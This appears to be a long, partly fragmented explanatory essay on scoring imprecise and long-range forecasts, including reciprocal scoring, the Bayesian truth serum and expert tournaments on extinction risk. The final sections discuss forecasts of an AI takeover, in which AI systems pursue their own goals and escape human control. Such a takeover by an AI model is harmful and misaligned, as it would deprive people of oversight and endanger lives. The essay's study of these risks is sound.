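Scoring the midpoint gives the same score to someone who says 10 to 90 percent and someone who says 49 to 51, so neither has a reason to report the width honestly. If the organiser scores the end nearer the outcome, forecasters get the best score by reporting 0 to 100 percent on every question. Under either of the last two rules, they do best by reporting a single number.

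Adjusting the midpoint score for width doesn't help, because forecasters will shrink their ranges to a point if the organiser penalises width and stretch them as far as they can if the organiser rewards it.

### The impossibility results

A cleverer formula won't solve the problem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, looked for a version of the Brier score that would suit separate lower and upper forecasts. In 2012 they proved that no continuous rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for such forecasts. (A rule is strictly proper if the truth is the forecaster's *only* best report, and continuous if tiny changes to a report never make the score jump.)

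In the version Singh and colleagues prove, a rule is proper if the truthful report has an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every probability in the forecaster's credal set. If that set runs from 0 to 100 percent, it includes both extremes, so "0 to 100 percent" must score at least as well as every other report whether or not the event happens. For a forecaster who believes 30 percent, "30 percent" must have an expected score at least as good as that of "0 to 100 percent". Since it can't score better in either case, the two reports must score the same in both. The same argument applies to every other number or range short of certainty, so under a proper rule the score can't depend on which of these the forecaster reports.

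Other proofs start from conditions that a reasonable measure of accuracy should meet. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, considers a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 5 and 95 percent. If the coin lands heads, the accuracy of a single probability of heads rises smoothly from the worst possible score at 0 percent to the best at 100 percent, so some probability must score the same as the range. If that probability and the range scored differently on tails, one would be more accurate on tails and equally accurate on heads. Schoenfield assumes that this can't happen between two coherent beliefs. So for any range, there is a single probability that is just as accurate whichever way the coin lands.

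Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, reach a similar result from different assumptions. They assume, for example, that adding probabilities farther from the truth than any already in a range shouldn't improve its score, and that adding closer ones shouldn't worsen it. They show that any measure that meets their conditions amounts to picking one probability from the range and scoring that. The organiser can choose the midpoint or some other point, but has to choose it without knowing the outcome. Dropping the requirement of continuity isn't a good way to get strict propriety, because the measure would have to jump almost everywhere.

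Joyce has replied that a vague belief might not have a single degree of accuracy, in which case its score would be a set of numbers. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help an organiser who needs to rank forecasters. For a range of 10 to 90 percent, the set of Brier scores is the same whether or not the event happens.

None of these results shows that believing a range is a mistake. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler compare a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur had mutton-chop whiskers with someone who believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president had them. The two are equally accurate about Arthur, although the historian has much better evidence. People defend ranges mainly because of the quality of the evidence, which accuracy on one question doesn't measure.

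Philosophers who want to justify ranges by their accuracy have had to change either the accuracy measure or the decision rule used with it. According to *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, only some combinations of measure and rule recommend ranges. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, object that the standard measures let people switch back and forth between a single number and a range without learning anything. Their alternative lets a person move arbitrarily from a range to a number, but not from a number to a range.

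### Drawing the weights at random

Singh and colleagues look for a way round the impossibility by involving whoever will use the forecast. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The decision-maker announces that they will turn the range into one probability with a randomly drawn weight, and explains how they will draw it. Every weight from 0 to 1 must be possible.
2. The forecaster reports a lower figure *a* and an upper figure *b*.
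3. The decision-maker draws a weight *w*, calculates *q* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*, and acts on *q*.
4. After the event resolves, the forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision earned.

The weight has to be drawn after the forecaster reports. If the forecaster knew it in advance, they could report *q* alone and get the same reward, and the decision-maker would never learn the rest of the range. Singh and colleagues prove that the random version is strictly proper, but their test of what is best for the forecaster differs from the one in the impossibility theorem.

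A worked example makes the difference clear. (The example is an illustration and doesn't come from their paper.) Suppose the reward is the Brier score of *q* and every weight is equally likely. If *m* is the midpoint of the reported range and *o* the outcome, the average score over all possible draws is

(*m* − *o*)² + (*b* − *a*)²/12

The second term is the extra penalty for spreading out *q*. For a range of 10 to 90 percent, it is 0.64/12, or 0.053. The range therefore receives an average penalty of 0.303 whether or not the event happens, compared with 0.25 for a plain 50 percent.

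That looks like a good reason to report 50 percent, unless forecasters judge their own belief by the same weight that the decision-maker draws. The scheme makes honesty best only under that condition. When the draw turns a range of 10 to 90 percent into 20 percent, forecasters must also treat the event as 20 percent likely, so they expect a score of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. When the draw gives 50 percent, they expect 0.25. Their expected score for the truthful report, averaged over every draw, is 0.197.

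| Report by someone who believes 10 to 90% | Average cost, whatever happens | Cost they expect if they judge by the drawn weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 49 to 51% | 0.250 | 0.247 |
| 10 to 90% | 0.303 | 0.197 |
| 0 to 100% | 0.333 | 0.200 |

Judged this way, reporting the true range scores better than reporting a narrower or wider one. But no forecaster can actually achieve the 0.197, because drawing a weight near the top of the range doesn't make the catastrophe any more likely. The forecaster's average score will still be 0.303. Over a hundred questions, someone who always reports 10 to 90 percent would accumulate about 5.3 more penalty points than someone who always reports 50 percent.

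The case for the assumption is that people with a credal set have no single probability to use in choosing between reports, so it is natural for them to borrow the decision-maker's way of weighing the ends. An adviser might do this out of concern for the client, wanting a cautious client to have the right upper figure and a bold one to have the right lower figure. But such an adviser would probably give an honest range without a scoring rule. Competitors in a tournament care about the score they actually get, and that score is better on average under every probability in their credal set if they say 50 percent, so the scheme fails as an incentive for them.

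### Rules that depend on the organiser or the user

Konek instead measures two kinds of error. In betting terms, a forecaster can accept a bet that loses or turn down one that would have won. A forecaster with a wide range accepts few bets, and so makes fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second. Konek's rules add the two together. They develop a programme that Konek (2019) proposed in *IP Scoring Rules*, arguing that imprecise methods lacked the accuracy-based defence that ordinary probabilities have.

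If we simplify by counting $1 tickets at every price from 0 to 100 cents equally, such a rule reduces to

*k* × (Brier score of the nearer end) + (1 − *k*) × (Brier score of the farther end)

where *k* is the weight on bets that lose. With *k* at 0.9, a range of 10 to 90 percent costs only 0.09 and beats a plain 50 percent, which still costs 0.25. But it is also the best report for someone whose probability is *exactly* 50 percent, and for someone who judges by the worst case and whose real range is 40 to 60. In general, a person with a single probability does best by dividing their odds by *k*/(1 − *k*), here 9, to get the lower end and multiplying by 9 to get the upper end. The width of the report therefore comes from the organiser's choice of *k* and says nothing about the forecaster's evidence.

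Konek aims to show that for any coherent set of beliefs there is some scoring rule by which no other report is sure to do better, but doesn't claim that a single rule makes everyone honest. This result would defend ranges against the charge that they are always irrational. However, an organiser would need to know how wide a person's range was before choosing the rule that suits it.

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) score a range by the decision it leads to, because they hold that it can't be evaluated "in the void". A user applies the worst-case rule to the range, and the resulting loss is the range's score. No forecast has a better worst-case expected score than the true set of probabilities, but for one fixed decision, a single number may do just as well.

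A range is most useful when the forecaster doesn't know who will rely on it, as the earlier example of the town and the outsider shows. When both judged a range of 10 to 90 percent by the worst case, the town paid for its precaution and the outsider refused a ticket with the same cost and benefit. Telling the town "90 percent" would have led to the same decision and the same score. But the outsider would have bought the ticket on hearing 90 percent, and the town wouldn't have paid on hearing 10. The only single number that allows both decisions is 50 percent, where acting and not acting are tied. Fröhlich and Williamson prove a general result of this kind: for any rival to the true set, there is some user whom the true set serves better.

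They also propose a test of calibration in which the forecaster insures the user against losses from using the forecast, at a premium equal to the worst expected loss in the range. Suppose the range is 10 to 30 percent and the user, who would lose 2 if the event happened, decides not to pay 1 for a precaution. The premium is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. The forecaster breaks even if the event happens after 30 percent of such forecasts in the worst conditions the forecaster has to allow for. At 40 percent, the forecaster loses 0.2 per forecast, which means the upper figure was too low.

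With single probabilities, good scores and good calibration go together. Fröhlich and Williamson find that this doesn't always hold for ranges. The forecast that leads to the best decisions may lead an insurer to set the wrong premium, so an organiser has to decide whether scores or calibration matter more. Testing ranges this way also requires many comparable decisions, so it suits loan defaults or hospital admissions much better than the end of civilisation.

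### What people with a range do under the ordinary Brier score

The organiser could keep the Brier score, rather than invent a rule for ranges, and study which single numbers people are willing to submit. Call a number defensible if it has the best expected score under at least one probability in the person's credal set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, a 2025 conference paper, that under any strictly proper rule the defensible numbers are exactly those in the credal set.

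The method also works for sets with gaps. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine finding a coin near a factory that makes only two kinds, one that lands heads 25 percent of the time and one that lands heads 75 percent of the time. Someone whose credal set contains only those two values would defend 25 percent and 75 percent but not 50 percent. An ordinary range from 25 to 75 percent would not show that gap.

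However, a forecaster submits only one number for scoring. The organiser has to ask about the others, and the scoring gives the forecaster no reason to answer carefully. The organiser can use the result to interpret the answers, but it doesn't ensure that they are honest.

The number someone submits may also depend on the scoring rule. A forecaster who judges by the worst case and has a range of 10 to 90 percent will submit 50 percent under the Brier score, because 50 guarantees a score of 0.25. With a range of 60 to 90 percent, they will submit 60, the value in that range closest to 50. Schervish and colleagues describe another strictly proper rule under which the number that guarantees a fixed score is about 58 percent, so the forecaster with the 10 to 90 range would submit that instead. Someone with a single probability would submit that probability under both rules.

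Betting prices can reflect distrust as well as belief. In the extreme case, forecasters who suspect the other side already knows the answer can protect themselves by offering to buy at 0 cents and sell at 100, whatever they believe.

### A record of many ranges

Once many events have resolved, an organiser can compare a forecaster's ranges with how often the events happened. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proposes testing whether the number of events that happened lies between the sum of the lower figures and the sum of the upper figures. A forecaster who gives each of twenty events a range of 10 to 90 percent passes if from 2 to 18 of them happen.

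That test is hard to fail. If all twenty events are independent and have a true probability of 50 percent, the chance of failing is about 1 in 25,000. A forecaster who always says 0 to 100 percent can't fail, as the paper acknowledges. The test can also be too harsh on a forecaster whose range only just includes the truth. If the twenty events each have a true probability of 10 percent, fewer than two will happen 39 percent of the time, and the forecaster will fail by chance. An organiser with a small sample should allow for this before criticising anyone's ranges.

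Adding up all the forecasts can also hide terrible ones. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a probability of 80 to 90 percent and none of them happens, then gives each of ten others 10 to 20 percent and they all happen. The lower bounds add up to 9 and the upper bounds to 11, and ten events happened, so the forecaster passes. Checking the two groups separately would expose the mistake.

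A record therefore needs a measure of informativeness as well as a check against frequencies. The average width of the ranges is one possible measure, and Cooke's method makes a similar adjustment for intervals, but forecasters can easily game width if it is used alone. About 36 percent of the Metaculus questions mentioned earlier resolved "yes", so someone who knew this and answered 35 to 37 percent every time would have passed the frequency test with very narrow ranges, without distinguishing one question from another.

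A better measure would show whether the forecaster gave higher probabilities to the events that happened, as the Brier score already does for single-number forecasts. A forecaster who always answered 36 percent would have scored 0.23 on those questions, while the site's pooled forecasts all scored below 0.14.

Outcomes can still show whether a person's best guesses are less reliable when their ranges are wide. Suppose a forecaster gives a best guess of 30 percent on a hundred questions, with a narrow range on half and a wide range on the other half. If 15 of the fifty events with narrow ranges happen, and 28 of the fifty with wide ranges, the best guesses were good for the first group and much too low for the second, so the wide ranges were a useful warning. If about 15 events had happened in each group, the best guesses would have been equally well calibrated, and the organiser would have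 no evidence from the outcomes that a wide range signals a less reliable best guess.

### Collect both, score the point

The organiser should ask for a best guess and a range, but score only the best guess. Lyon (2017) argues in *Vague Credence* that a single probability and a range describe different aspects of one vague belief, which is a theoretical reason to collect both. Lyon also reports evidence that using them together can improve pooled forecasts.

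The developers of the IDEA protocol scored only the best guess in the US intelligence tournament. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, a study of a medical expert system, also converted experts' imprecise probabilities into single ones before applying the Brier score. It warns that some diseases will produce poor scores because their symptoms aren't clear-cut, so experts rightly give many probabilities near 50 percent. An organiser should therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, since someone who chose only easy ones will otherwise look more skilful than they are.

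Forecasters should know before they answer which number will be scored. If they think the organiser may score the midpoint of their range, they may shift the ends to put the midpoint where they want it, and they may narrow the range if they think a wide one looks bad. The organiser can tell them that the range is for the decision-maker and won't affect their score.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance, with a range of 5 to 50 percent, that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people by the end of 2031. The forecast scores 0.04 if no such event happens and 0.64 if one does. The range doesn't affect either score. But it would matter to a government considering a precaution that is worth taking only if the chance is above 10 percent, because the best guess is above that threshold and the lower end is below it. Knowing this, the government can choose a decision rule or pay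 for more research without waiting until 2031 for the score.

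## Scoring forecasters by how well they predict one another

Researchers can't score forecasts of human extinction in the usual way, partly because the wait would be too long. Some instead score forecasters on how well they predict what other skilled forecasters will say, which can be checked within days.

### Why extinction forecasts resist scoring

Suppose an organiser promises to pay forecasters in 2100 for predicting whether humanity will be extinct by then, and the payment is $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. If humanity survives, a forecaster who reported a 10 percent chance of extinction collects $99, and one who reported zero collects $100. If humanity dies out, neither collects anything. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting zero, whatever they believe, because the Brier score rewards honesty only if they can collect in both cases.

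The delay weakens even this incentive. At 3 percent interest, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 11 cents today, and most of today's forecasters won't be alive then.

There is also only one case to learn from. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of extinction was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. These forecasts imply survival probabilities of 97 and 99.62 percent, so seeing humanity survive should shift anyone's odds between the two by less than 3 percent. Extinction would shift the odds towards the experts by a factor of about eight, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

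People who act on a warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose the risk is 20 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and governments cut the risk by one percentage point for each percentage point in a published forecast. The only accurate forecast is 10 percent, which lowers the risk to 10 percent and has an expected Brier score of 0.09. A forecast of 20 percent leads governments to remove the risk, so it is inaccurate but gets a better score of 0.04. Asking for the risk "if governments do nothing" avoids the problem, but that question never resolves if governments act.

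The forecast "AI will cause human extinction by 2100" is still meaningful, because it specifies an event and a date and will turn out true or false. Someone who gives it a 20 percent chance probably also expects some warning signs that other people could look for. But the organiser lacks a way to reward good forecasts while the forecasters are alive.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying forecasters for predicting one another. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes. The organiser can pay as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question won't resolve for decades or can never resolve, such as how many people would have died under a policy that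 nobody adopted.

The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Players in such a contest can settle on any answer they expect one another to give. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that skilled forecasters will expect one another to be accurate, and so will converge on the most accurate answer.

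In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize if all three answers match. They could all settle on 0, because anyone who then changed their answer would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too. The argument depends on everyone who does the modelling reaching the same answer, which is plainly untrue of AI risk.

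Karger and colleagues accept that forecasters might still copy a bias they expect in others, do little work, or collude with a friend in the other group. To discourage this, they suggest anonymous teams, visible contributions to discussion and forecasters with reputations to protect. Private information is harder to deal with. A forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article has no reason to use it if the other group hasn't seen it. They propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent. For a rarer insight that each person has a 1 percent chance of finding, it is about 60 percent.

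Information that everyone shares can also distort forecasts. Suppose a published estimate is that pandemics will kill 100 million people, Anna's own research points to 500 million, and she trusts the two equally. Her best estimate is 300 million. She expects the other forecasters' research to average 300 million as well, but they will also average it with the published figure, so she should predict that they'll say 200 million. If they are making the same adjustment, she should say 150 million. If they expect that too, she should say 125 million, and so on down to the published figure. Forecasters who also care about the truth will stop somewhere above it.

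The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this result by assuming that forecasters share no starting estimate. AI risk forecasters usually do share one, for example from the list of earlier estimates in the 2022 tournament's briefing material.

### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each group. One group competed to be closest to the real outcomes and another to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who won.

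| Basis for the prizes | Error of best guess | Error of all five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

The errors are group medians in standard deviations, measured from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better. On best guesses, people trying to match superforecasters did about as well as people trying to match reality, and both clearly beat the lottery group.

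The group predicting superforecasters' forecasts did slightly worse when the researchers scored all five percentiles that participants gave for each quantity. But that measure adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the truth, so it penalises wide intervals even when they are well calibrated. The group competing on real outcomes gave narrower intervals on eight of the ten questions. For new Covid-19 cases in New York, its typical interval ran from 122 to 348, while the other group's ran from 122 to 413. The difference in scores may therefore be weak evidence of which group judged its uncertainty better.

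This is good evidence that the prize makes people forecast carefully. It is much weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because participants were predicting outcomes less than four weeks away and could all look up the same past data.

A second study is closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid-19 under 13 policy options, from mask mandates to a vaccine prize. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their combined median forecast was too low. Assuming no sudden change in policy, it was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021.

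Afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. On average, they estimated the difference at 15 percent.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, is a scoring method designed to remove that reason. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

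ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

The method works because a person's own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. Someone worried about AI is one example of a worried person, so they should expect worry to be more common than an unworried person would. They should also expect the panel as a whole to underestimate how many people are worried.

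Suppose a panel is asked whether the risk of extinction from AI is above 1 percent. Everyone begins by thinking it equally likely that 60 percent or 20 percent of the panel believe "yes". Someone who believes "yes" should then raise the probability of the 60 percent case to three in four, and predict that 50 percent of the panel will say "yes". Someone who believes "no" should lower it to one in three, and predict 33 percent. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

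| Answer | Score if 60% say "yes" | Score if 20% say "yes" | Expected by someone who believes "yes" | Expected by someone who believes "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| "No" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of people expect to do better by telling the truth, provided that the panel is large enough that one answer barely affects the averages, everyone else is honest, and people start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion might be. The incentive also disappears if people already know what share gives each answer, and AI researchers have seen several surveys that report such shares. If everyone has seen a recent survey in which 20 percent said "yes", they will all predict 20 percent, and both answers will score zero.

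According to Karger and colleagues, a 2017 study found that the method made people more honest in online surveys. They also describe a related method called choice-matching, in which people's pay depends partly on how well others who gave the same answer predicted the panel's answers. People who share an opinion tend to make similar predictions, so people can expect to earn more by giving the answer they really believe, which groups them with those who think as they do.

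Because an honest panel can still be wrong, Prelec and two colleagues later adapted the idea to look for correct answers. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. The correct answer is therefore more common than people predict, even if most people answer wrongly. The method works when the people who are right understand the common mistake better than the people who make it. That condition is hard to check in arguments about AI, where each side believes it understands the other's mistake.

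### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest use of these ideas in forecasting extinction was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

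Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers offered most of the prize money for persuasive arguments, for predicting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and for guessing other people's forecasts, rather than paying directly for extinction forecasts. On questions about dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had recommended this pairing, which they call shadowing, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. It discourages unusual opinions less than plain reciprocal scoring does, because people can predict the consensus without pretending to share it.

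In the forecasts for 2100, a catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of humanity would die within five years, and extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI (AI experts only) | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who estimated a high risk from AI also tended to estimate high risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general, which arguments about AI alone would be unlikely to settle.

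Participants who commented on the announcement gave practical reasons why so few people changed their minds. One said that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that a single pandemic question had taken him about 90 minutes. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex subjects. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Another explanation, from Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome will soon embarrass them by proving them wrong.

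A follow-up project suggests that the format alone did not cause the disagreement. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the project in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). It brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25 percent and another that put it at about 0.1 percent. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

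The two groups did agree on more than Karger expected. Both gave roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. These outcomes included extinction and the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

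### What skill at predicting people shows

The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If predicting others' forecasts well is a sign of good judgement, this is a reason to give the lower estimates more weight.

The argument for treating these scores as a sign of forecasting skill is that a person can't reliably predict what well-informed people will say without knowing much of what they know. It has some support on ordinary questions. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, reports that scores based on other people's forecasts identify good forecasters almost as well as scores based on real outcomes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock are more cautious. They call such scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they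 have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict results that can be checked.

The tournament's own results give reasons for doubt. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they better predicted other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may simply have known one another's opinions.

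People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which could produce the same pattern without any skill. Suppose everyone predicts that both groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI will match their own. Someone whose estimate is 1 percent will miss the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the experts' 3 percent by a factor of about three. Someone at 20 percent will miss them by factors of 53 and 7. The person at 1 percent will look much more perceptive, though both simply predicted their own estimate. If the organiser measures errors in percentage points, even someone at 0.001 percent will look perceptive, because both of their predictions will be within 3 points.

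Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were strongly concerned about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This mistake might make one trust their judgement a little less, but people can misjudge other forecasters and still be right about AI.

A score based on agreement also can't reveal an error that everyone shares. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect would matter. If all the participants saw percentages and this raised their estimates by similar amounts, they would have predicted one another just as well.

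The panel's composition also affects the target. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Predicting the experts' median therefore partly meant predicting whom the organisers had recruited.

Accuracy on real events would be better evidence, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the tournament's first 38 questions to resolve and their views on long-run risk. The link between predicting others well and giving low risk estimates is therefore weak evidence that those estimates are right.

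### Wide ranges and minority views

Someone whose own range is 10 to 90 percent can do very well at reciprocal scoring without settling their opinion, because they need to know only that the median expert will say about 3 percent. If the organiser collects only these predictions, nobody records the range, and an undecided panel may look like one that agrees on 3 percent.

A person with a firm minority view has a reason to conceal it. Suppose they believe the risk is 50 percent and expect the other group's median to be 3 percent. Under a squared penalty, they would expect a penalty of 0.22 for reporting 50 percent and none for reporting 3 percent. The organiser can fix this by asking forecasters for their own forecast separately, as the tournament did, and by making clear how that question differs from predicting the other group's median. At least one superforecaster on the Longitudinal Expert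 AI Panel confused the two.

Separate questions protect minority views when forecasters report them, but an analyst can still suppress those views later by giving more weight to forecasters with good reciprocal scores. Worried forecasters who know they are in the minority will keep their influence, while those who wrongly think most colleagues agree with them will lose it, even if their reasons for worrying are just as good.

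The organiser could also ask participants to predict the median lower and upper bounds of the other group's ranges. Scoring these predictions would reward participants for knowing how undecided the other group is, but it wouldn't show whether the evidence justifies that indecision.

The Bayesian truth serum is more favorable to wide ranges and minority views. It scores answers against other answers rather than against the event, so it isn't covered by the proofs that no ordinary scoring rule can reward people for reporting a range honestly. One of the options could be "I can't narrow it down beyond 10 to 90 percent," and forecasters who chose it would earn a bonus if more people chose it than the panel predicted. However, they would need to predict fairly precisely how others will answer, even if they have no precise view of AI themselves.

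The same bonus could encourage people to reveal opinions they usually keep to themselves. If Jacob Coxon is right that many AI executives and senior researchers are more frightened than they admit, the answer "above 10 percent" should be more common in an anonymous survey than the respondents predict. Campaigners who openly put the risk above 90 percent would gain little, because everyone already knows roughly how few there are.

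## Testing long-range forecasts on smaller and earlier events

An organiser can score people's predictions of one another's forecasts within days, but those scores don't depend on events in the outside world. Organisers can also test forecasts against real events that happen sooner than a global catastrophe or do less damage. The simplest such evidence is another year without a catastrophe, but it is weaker than most people expect.

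### What quiet years show

Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 50 percent chance over the next 75 years and another gives it 1 percent. Both think each year carries the same risk if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. The first forecast implies a 0.5^(10/75), or 91.2 percent, chance of ten years without the catastrophe, and the second implies a 0.99^(10/75), or 99.9 percent, chance. Ten such years would therefore favour the 1 percent forecaster by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should then split their confidence about 52 to 48 in favour of the 1 percent forecaster.

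A range hardly changes either. If *p* is a person's probability for the full 75 years, their probability for the 65 that remain is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(65/75)

A range of 10 to 90 percent becomes about 9 to 86 percent. This small drop comes entirely from having fewer years left, since the yearly risk at each end of the range doesn't change. Anyone who expects the danger to arrive late learns even less. For example, a person who thinks AI can't become dangerous before 2045 was already certain that the years before then would pass without an AI disaster.

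How much a quiet period counts against a worried forecaster depends almost entirely on the probability they gave to a catastrophe in that period.

| Worried forecaster's probability for the period | How far a quiet period favours someone who said 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 30% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 9.9 to 1 |

If the event does not happen, how low the rival's forecast was makes little difference. Compared with someone who said 10 percent, the evidence favors a rival who said one in a billion by 1.11 to 1, and a rival who said 1 percent by 1.10 to 1. Forecasts with short deadlines are easier to test because they put more probability on each year. Three years without the event are stronger evidence against a claim of 30 percent within three years than ten such years are against a claim of 50 percent within 75 years.

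### The short-dated forecasts of 2026

Paul Christiano made a forecast of this kind in November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and run things as humans do today, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, but he hoped governments would step in, which would make the risk lower.

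A week later an interviewer asked him about the risk over the next year. Speaking as a private citizen, he answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to the transcript in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, and significantly more than 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turns this into a point estimate. Taken literally, his answer means only that the risk was above about 3 percent, the midpoint between 1 and 10 percent in log odds.

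If AI development continued at full speed for three years without the predicted event, the evidence would favour a 1 percent forecast over the coin-flip forecast by 2 to 1. If governments slow AI down, the coin-flip forecast won't resolve, because its condition will have failed. One year without the predicted event would favour a 1 percent forecast over a 10 percent forecast by only 1.1 to 1. If Christiano renewed that 10 percent forecast every November and a rival always answered 1 percent, it would take about 24 years without the event for the record to favour the rival by 10 to 1.

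Evan Hubinger's forecast of "more than 10 percent" within a decade is harder to test because it has no upper bound. Ten years without the event would favour a forecaster who said 1 percent over Hubinger by 1.1 to 1 if he meant 11 percent, and by 2.5 to 1 if he meant 60 percent.

Christiano also gave a forecast that could teach us much more. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. If someone else says 3 percent, the arrival of superintelligence within the year would favour Christiano's forecast by 11 to 1, and its absence would favour the other forecast by about 1.5 to 1. People would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence. It could arrive without a takeover, but it is a step towards the outcome he fears, and he changed his own mind because of steps like it. Constantin reports that one reason for Christiano's alarm was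 the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

### Questions chosen to change people's minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a systematic search for such steps. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change this estimate a lot and were at least 10 percent likely. Some of these events depended on earlier ones, so the researchers call the result a tree. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions with deadlines such as 2030 and 2050.

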